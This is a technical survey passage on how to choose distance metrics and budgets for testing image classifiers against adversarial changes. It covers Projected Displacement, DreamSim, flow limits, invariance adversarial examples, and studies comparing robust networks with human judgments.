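These results show that training within one learned distance doesn't guarantee robustness within another, but they don't establish that the new attacks are stronger at the same visibility. For the pixel changes that Ghazanfari and colleagues tested, R-LPIPS distances are much smaller than LPIPS distances, so the same limit of 0.5 may allow larger alterations under R-LPIPS. A fair comparison would set the two limits so that viewers detect the same share of images from each attack.

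### Projected Displacement

Projected Displacement (PD) depends on the classification task as well as on the image, and doesn't try to match human vision. According to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, an alteration should count as large if it moves the image towards a different class, and as small if it moves it in a direction where the correct label stays the same.

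Treat the image as a point, with one coordinate for each pixel value. A direction is unsafe if the image eventually acquires a different correct label when it moves that way. Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, but every training image $\tilde{x}$ of another class supplies one, since moving all the way from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ certainly changes the label. For an alteration $\delta=\hat{x}-x$, the distance is

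$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\max\big(\delta\cdot u,\,0\big)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}.$$

The product $\delta\cdot u$ is how far the alteration moves the image along the unsafe direction $u$. The denominator estimates how far the image can go in that direction before its label changes. The label must change before the image reaches $\tilde{x}$, so the paper sets $\beta$ to 1/2, which puts the estimated boundary halfway. An alteration that goes all the way to $\tilde{x}$ then scores at least 2, and one that goes halfway scores at least 1, which is the natural budget.

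For ImageNet, the method stores 50 training images from each of the 1,000 classes, chosen so that every image in the class points in a similar direction to at least one of them. PD needs no neural network, but the stored images contain about 7.5 billion pixel values.

### A two-pixel example of PD

Take an image with two pixels, $x=(0.2,0.5)$, and two stored images of other classes, $(1.0,0.5)$ and $(0.2,0.9)$. The first is 0.8 away along the first pixel, so its estimated boundary is at 0.4. The second is 0.4 away along the second pixel, with a boundary at 0.2. The distance is therefore

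$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}=\max\big(2.5\,\delta_1,\;5\,\delta_2,\;0\big).$$

| Alteration $\delta$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| (0, −0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

All three alterations have the same size under the pixel norms, but only the second exceeds a PD budget of 1. The third has a PD of zero because it moves the input away from one stored image without bringing it closer to the other.

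The budget only requires $\delta_1\le0.4$ and $\delta_2\le0.2$. Each stored image adds one such flat boundary, so it is easy to bring an alteration back within the budget. The quickest method divides the alteration by its PD score, which works because doubling an alteration doubles its score. For $\delta=(0.3,0.3)$, which has a score of 1.5, this gives $(0.2,0.2)$. A slower method moves the alteration straight to the boundary it exceeds most, and repeats if necessary. Here it gives $(0.3,0.2)$, which keeps more of the original change.

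The paper calls the slower method exact, which is true in this example because the boundaries meet at a right angle. In general, the method can stop at an allowed alteration that isn't the closest. That doesn't matter much for an attack, although it can leave part of the budget unused.

A limit on PD can also allow alterations of any size, because an alteration that doesn't move the image towards any stored picture scores zero. The paper acknowledges this, and adds that PD can't detect images unlike anything in the training data or rank two harmless alterations by how similar they look.

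A PD budget can also allow edits that change an image's label. Suppose the nearest stored digit of another class differs from the original in 100 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other. If an attacker makes 35 of those changes, the score for that stored digit is $2\times35/100=0.7$, which is within the budget. In Sharif's study, edits of about 35 pixels were enough to make participants read a different digit.

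### Small shifts under PD

A small shift moves pixel values to new places without changing them, so apart from the border the sum of their squares stays the same. In that case, with $\beta=1/2$, the formula becomes

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2+2\,\delta\cdot\tilde{x}}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2^2},$$

or zero if the result is negative. If the stored pictures have nothing in common with the pattern of changes, the term $\delta\cdot\tilde{x}$ is close to zero. A shift then fits within a budget of 1 as long as its $L_2$ distance is smaller than the $L_2$ distance to the nearest stored image of another class.

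This threshold allows much larger changes than an ordinary limit on pixel changes, and it suits smooth pictures well. For example, if the 32-by-32 picture has a black left half and a white right half, and the only stored image is plain grey (0.5), moving the edge by one pixel gives a PD of 0.125, although the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest possible.

The one-pixel stripes still fail. A one-pixel shift reverses every value, so every change points towards the stored image's value. The PD score for any stored image is

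$$\frac{2\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_1}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2^2}\;\ge\;2,$$

because no difference exceeds 1, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. No choice of stored images can bring this shift within a budget of 1. PD compares pixels at fixed positions, so it has the same difficulty with fine detail as the pixel norms.

### Comparison with DreamSim

DreamSim is a more recent learned distance, fine-tuned on a large set of human similarity judgments. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* compares DreamSim with PD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 150 harmless alterations (30 types, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each). The harmful alterations replace a photograph with one from another class.

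PD and DreamSim could separate most of the harmless alterations from the replacements with a single budget, but $L_\infty$ couldn't because many harmless alterations were as large as a replacement. PD did this without human similarity judgments or a trained network, which is useful for images people find hard to compare.

However, replacing the whole picture is an easy case, and PD uses this kind of replacement to define its unsafe directions. A harder test would use small edits that change the label, such as those Sharif and colleagues made to digits by hand. The paper also assumes the other alterations are harmless without asking viewers to label them.

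The paper gives individual scores for distortions of one lionfish photograph, including several warps. The paper's approximate budgets are 0.5 for $L_\infty$, 1 for PD and 0.25 for DreamSim. The "object only" column reports a version of PD that excludes pixels outside the main object.

| Alteration | $L_\infty$ | PD | PD, object only | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 2.51 | 0.64 |
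| Elastic warp | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Ripple | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| Pinch and twirl | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Change of perspective | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Brighter image | 0.47 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 0.49 |

All four warps fit within the PD budget but exceed the $L_\infty$ budget. DreamSim assigns them distances near zero, far smaller than the distance it assigns to noise. The object-only version of PD is less tolerant and scores the change of perspective at twice the budget. Ordinary PD also excludes the brighter image, because brightening moves the photograph towards every bright picture of another class. These scores come from a single photograph, so they only illustrate how the distances can differ.

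The paper also tested six ImageNet classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. It ran AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255, then reduced each alteration until it also met a PD limit. With the PD limit added, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the worst classifier's rose from 4% to 17%.

The higher scores don't show that the attack had been relying on changes of label. As written, the test also sets the PD limit to 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the natural budget of 1. A PD limit of 1 would rarely have mattered. For example, if a stored image differs from the original by 0.3 at every value, an alteration of 16/255 can reach a PD score of at most 0.42. The attack also didn't account for the PD limit during its search, so an attack designed for both limits might find failures that this one missed.

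## Choosing a threat metric for a given purpose

The choice of threat metric depends on what the classifier is for. A pixel budget of 8/255 excludes most one-pixel shifts of an image, and a flow budget excludes faint noise. Learned and task-based distances allow some shifts and some noise, along with other changes the tester may not have intended to allow.

### Three purposes

Suppose the classifier screens uploaded photographs and a moderator may look at some of them. The metric has to include every change that an attacker could make without alerting the moderator, such as faint noise, slight warps, small colour shifts and mixtures of these. It also has to exclude changes that make the image show something else. A flow budget based on viewers' judgments, combined with a small pixel budget, covers much of this range. An attack within an LPIPS budget may find other mixtures, but people should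 check the images it produces.

When a camera sorts parts on a conveyor belt, nobody is trying to hide anything, so it doesn't matter whether a change is visible. The metric has to include shifts, rotations and changes of perspective as large as those expected in use, and bending if the parts are flexible. It has to exclude movements that change the right answer, such as turning a 6 upside down. Limiting only the maximum displacement $\delta$ works poorly, because a $\delta$ large enough for a 10-degree rotation also allows severe local scrambling. It works better to set a range of angles and shifts for the whole image, then allow a small extra flow with its own $\delta$ and smoothness bound $\gamma$.

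Comparing machine vision with human vision requires both image changes that people ignore and changes that alter what people see. The distance mostly ranks the images from slightly to heavily altered. If people and the classifier label the same images, an imperfect distance distorts the scale equally for both. But choosing those images with a learned distance is risky, because its network may share the classifier's peculiarities.

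| | Pixel norm | Flow limits ($\delta$ and $\gamma$) | LPIPS | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Faint noise, slight recolouring | Small shifts, turns and bends | Some noise, warps and colour changes | Many large changes, but not shifts of fine detail |
| Exclusion of label changes | Only with a very small budget | Usually, if both limits are small | No guarantee | Excludes replacement by a stored image, but allows some small edits |
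| Projection onto the budget | Exact and fast | Easy for $\delta$, slower with $\gamma$ | Approximate | Fast, but may miss the closest allowed image |
| Proof | Best developed | Feasible for small networks and movements of about half a pixel | Must also cover the measuring network | Flat boundaries should help |
| Resistance to gaming | A large budget lets an attacker redraw the object | Jagged flows can imitate noise unless $\gamma$ is small | An attacker can mislead the measuring network | Changes that move away from every stored image cost nothing |

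Projected Displacement is the easiest of the four to adapt to a particular task. According to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, a tester can add a hierarchy of classes, so that confusing two breeds of dog counts differently from confusing a dog with a truck. None of the four suits every purpose, and with each the tester still has to make decisions about label changes, thresholds and combinations.

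### When a warp changes the correct label

A handwritten 1 with a short flag at the top turns into a 7 if the flag grows. Under a smoothness bound $\gamma$ below 1, a warp can stretch a horizontal line of $L$ pixels to at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}$$

pixels. With $\gamma=0.1$, a flag of 4 pixels can grow to 4.4 pixels, which changes nothing. With $\gamma=0.5$ it can grow to 8 pixels, and many people would then read a 7. The ends of the flag have to move apart by 4 pixels, so this warp also needs a $\delta$ of at least 2. Small limits on $\delta$ and $\gamma$ therefore exclude it, unless the original digit was already close to a 7.

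A continuous warp that doesn't fold also keeps the number of holes in a shape. It can bend a 1 into a 2, 3, 5 or 7, but not into an 8. (On a pixel grid, a narrow gap can still blur shut.)

If the budget includes a warp that changes the label people give an image, a classifier that keeps its original label is wrong but is scored as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an image that causes this error an invariance adversarial example. They studied pixel norms on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers had trained networks to withstand large pixel changes.

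Their attack starts from a digit and finds the closest training image from another class. To get a closer match, it may rotate the training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them or resize them. For $L_0$, it copies only the groups of pixels that matter. For $L_\infty$, it moves every pixel towards the other digit as far as the budget allows. At a budget of 0.4, a blank pixel can darken to 40% ink and a solid one can fade to 60%, which is often enough to turn the digit into the other one.

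Forty people labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on a new label. The last two columns show how often two networks gave the new label to images that people had relabelled.

| Automated attack | People relabelled | Undefended network agrees | PGD-trained network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 25 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
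| $L_\infty$ = 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| $L_\infty$ = 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The PGD-trained network was trained on $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, so only the middle row lies within that budget. That row contains few images, but the undefended network agreed with people more often than any defended network in the study did, on all three attacks. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand, people relabelled 26% of them at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

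Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified network, whose developers had proved that at least 87% of its answers on the test set were correct and would stay the same under any $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on only 12%. A program that always repeated the original label would have scored about the same. The proof is correct, but a budget of 0.4 allows changes that alter the label people give, and the network should not keep its answer under those changes.

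A budget of 0.4 is extreme, and nobody uses it for photographs, but networks trained with smaller budgets were affected too. One trained at 0.2 kept the old label on the relabelled digits more often than an undefended network did.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the test set contains few of the in-between shapes on which an overly stable network fails. It also contains shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and small pixel changes hardly affect that number. Training on large warps could go wrong in the same way if it teaches a network to ignore the length of the flag on a 1.

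Nor can a tester hope for a distance that avoids the problem altogether. Write $O(x)$ for the label that people give to $x$. A distance that always agreed with people would satisfy

$$D(x,x_1)<D(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever}\quad O(x_1)=O(x)\neq O(x_2).$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance metric is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because a program with such a metric and one labelled image per class could classify any other image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one. The result applies to flow measures and learned distances as well as pixel norms. However, a test can use an imperfect metric if its budget is too small to change the true class of the images it uses.

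A tester has to decide how large a deformation to allow before asking people to label the image again. To check a proposed budget, the tester can adapt the MNIST attack to flows by bending each test image towards its nearest neighbours from other classes, as far as $\delta$ and $\gamma$ permit, and then show the results to people. If people change the labels of more than a few images, the budget is too large. Random warps are a weaker check because they rarely move an image towards another class.

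### One threshold or many

The borderline 1 needs a smaller budget than a plain vertical stroke. For any distance, the largest safe budget for an image $x$ lies just below

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{D(x,\hat{x}) : \text{people give }\hat{x}\text{ a different label}\}.$$

A single budget for the whole test set is safe for every image only if it is below the smallest $\varepsilon^*$ in the set, excluding images that people can't read at all. A few ambiguous images can therefore force the budget so low that the test becomes trivially easy for all the others.

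Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each image, but note that this requires either a principled automatic method or human feedback on every image. Projected Displacement is one attempt at an automatic method. It measures each change against the distance to stored pictures of other classes. Human feedback may cost less than expected. For a different purpose, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, collected ten judgments on each of 1,008 images. They paid 64 people $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $256 in total. Testing four strengths of warp would cost about four times as much.

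If people relabel an altered image, $\varepsilon^*$ is no larger than that image's distance from the original. If they keep the original label, $\varepsilon^*$ may still be no larger than that distance, because they might have relabelled a different image equally far from the original. A sensible compromise is to use one budget for the whole test and lower it only for images where people have confirmed a label change within that budget. The tester has to do this before running any classifier. Removing bad images afterwards, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, is a reasonable way to estimate how many there are, but it removes different images for different classifiers.

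Setting a separate threshold for each image prevents label changes, but it doesn't fix a poor distance metric. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple pasted over the bird, and the same photograph with random noise that people can't see. Both changes have an $L_2$ distance of 19, so any $L_2$ threshold for that photograph either allows the pineapple or excludes the invisible noise.

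### Joining metrics with "and" or "or"

A tester can also combine two metrics. Let $A$ be the set of images within a pixel budget and $B$ the set within a flow budget. The tester can require images to meet both budgets, which gives the intersection $A\cap B$, or accept images that meet either, which gives the union $A\cup B$.

Sharif and colleagues warn that neither operation repairs every fault. Intersection can remove bad images, but $A\cap B$ still omits any image that looks like the original and is missing from $A$. Union can add missing good images, but $A\cup B$ still includes any image in $A$ that people would relabel. Limiting both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ is a useful intersection. Intersecting a pixel budget with a flow budget would be a mistake for most purposes, because it would exclude nearly every shift of a sharp edge. These two budgets should be combined by union, provided that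 each is already safe by itself.

An attacker doesn't have to choose between them, however. Warping an image and then adding noise produces

$$\hat{x}=\text{warp}(x,f)+n,$$

with the flow $f$ and the noise $n$ each inside its own budget. This set contains everything in $A\cup B$ and much more. The extra images matter in practice, since every defended network in *Joint Adversarial Training* did worse under both kinds of change together than under either alone.

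Tramèr and colleagues tried the combination on MNIST with rotations and shifts in place of flows. During training, they moved each digit in ten random ways, attacked each copy with 40 steps of PGD and kept the most damaging result. Networks had more difficulty withstanding the combined attack as the noise budget grew. The researchers had expected this, because with enough noise a moved 8 and a moved 3 can become the same image, and a classifier can't give one image two labels. Networks trained on the combination also agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, although those trained with large noise budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

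Testers can check for that failure before training anything by searching for pairs of differently labelled images that the allowed geometric distortions can bring within $2\varepsilon$ of each other under $L_\infty$. The image halfway between the two distorted images then lies within $\varepsilon$ of both, so no classifier can be robust to the combined budget on both originals.

For attacks that a person may inspect, the combined set is the right one to test, because the attacker can use both warps and noise. But viewers who accept a given warp and a given amount of noise separately may not accept them together, so the tester has to show people the combined images and, if necessary, reduce both budgets.

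### Attackers who need no small change

All of this assumes that the attacker wants to stay close to an original image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most real attackers don't. They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

- The altered image must be indistinguishable from a given original.
- It must keep the content of a given original, such as a particular person's face.
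- It can be any image that doesn't look suspicious.
- It can be any image that carries a certain message, such as an advertisement in spam.
- It can be anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" finds no compelling example of a real product where an attacker would need to make a change people can't notice. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker might not even need to alter anything, because every classifier with errors on its test set already fails on some ordinary images. Many defences, including Laidlaw's LPIPS training, lower accuracy on unaltered images, which can make such failures easier to find.

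Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network without limiting the size of the change. They left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the background freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. They also drew a single straight line across the image at a random position and angle. Half the time, this caused an error within six tries. A flow budget wouldn't have covered these attacks either, because a warp can't add a new line.

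This is a strong objection to security claims, and it favours a budget that preserves the label over one that hides the change. For example, filming a screen from an angle deforms the image a lot but leaves its content clear. The objection does not apply to the camera on the conveyor belt, because there is no attacker.

The argument for small-change tests is that they help diagnose what a classifier relies on. If moving the edges in a photograph by a third of a pixel turns "dog" into "truck", the classifier was relying on details that people don't use, whether or not anyone would carry out the attack. Small changes are also convenient because the correct label of a slightly altered image is already known, whereas larger changes require someone to label each image. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, writes in a footnote that research on small changes is useful basic science if it reveals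 how networks work. But the paper observes that the best defences against small pixel changes hadn't helped against other attacks.

Goodfellow also proposes judging a defence by how often attackers are present. Let $C_0$ and $A_0$ be an undefended network's accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, and $C_1$ and $A_1$ the defended network's. If a share $q$ of the images comes from attackers, the defence is worth having when

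$$q>\frac{C_0-C_1}{(C_0-C_1)+(A_1-A_0)}.$$

For the several-step CIFAR-10 networks in *Joint Adversarial Training*, training on pixel changes is worthwhile if more than 18% of images carry a pixel attack, and training on flows is worthwhile if more than 6% carry a flow attack. For rotations and shifts, the threshold is about 2%, based on Engstrom's figures for training on the worst of ten. Stronger attacks would lower $A_1$ and raise these thresholds. Even so, robustness to movement looks more worthwhile than robustness to pixel changes, especially as tilted cameras are common.

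### Robust networks and human categories

If tests with small image changes reveal what a network relies on, a network that passes them might process images more like people do. Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence for this.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident, then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, one of their measures is

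$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

which is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10 images varies equally in every direction. For an undefended network, $d$ was about 3,060. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. Across 18 networks, greater robustness to pixel changes went with lower values, but even the most robust networks remained far from the photographs.

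This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because a collection of cat photographs is much narrower than the set of images people would call a cat, which includes drawings, noisy pictures and warped images. Still, people wouldn't confidently see a cat in most of the noise-like images that the undefended network accepted.

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures on which two ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car". They drew the pairs from four classifiers trained against $L_\infty$ changes of 4/255, then asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, whereas the majority vote of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

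The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so whenever one matched a person, the other didn't. It is more informative that none of the four classifiers stood out. If one had drawn its categories where people do, it would have scored about 86% and the others would have scored lower. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, each classifier was right only about half the time.

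Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, allow a fairer comparison with people. They agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time on average, while viewers agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers agreed with viewers no more often than the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trend across Salvatore's 18 networks, which ranged from undefended to highly robust, because all 17 classifiers came from near the top of a leaderboard. Reznik and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one. Some robustness seems to bring a network into closer agreement with people, but a higher leaderboard score is not evidence that agreement improves further.

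Both studies concern networks that trained on pixel changes, so neither shows whether training on warps would do better.

The opposite test looks for large changes that people see and the classifier misses. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searches for an image that satisfies

$$D(x,\hat{x})>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad F(\hat{x})=c_x,$$

so the distance has a minimum instead of a maximum, and the classifier must keep its correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack turned photographs into coloured noise at an $L_2$ distance of about 16 while the classifier stayed almost 100% confident. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8%. Adversarial training made no difference: a network with 45% accuracy under PGD kept its answer on every image.

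The human data are limited, with only 12 judgments at the largest distance, and most of Borji's evidence comes from other networks used in place of people. The viewers mostly answered "cannot tell", an option that the classifier didn't have. These images aren't invariance adversarial examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people didn't give them a new label. But they do show that a classifier's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a picture contains anything recognisable.

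A comparison of human and machine vision needs both kinds of test. A tester could ripple photographs at increasing values of $\gamma$, show them to people and to the classifier, and plot the accuracy of each. If the classifier's accuracy drops while people still recognise the pictures, it is too sensitive to the warp. If it still names objects that people can no longer make out, it is relying on features that survive the warp but that people don't use.
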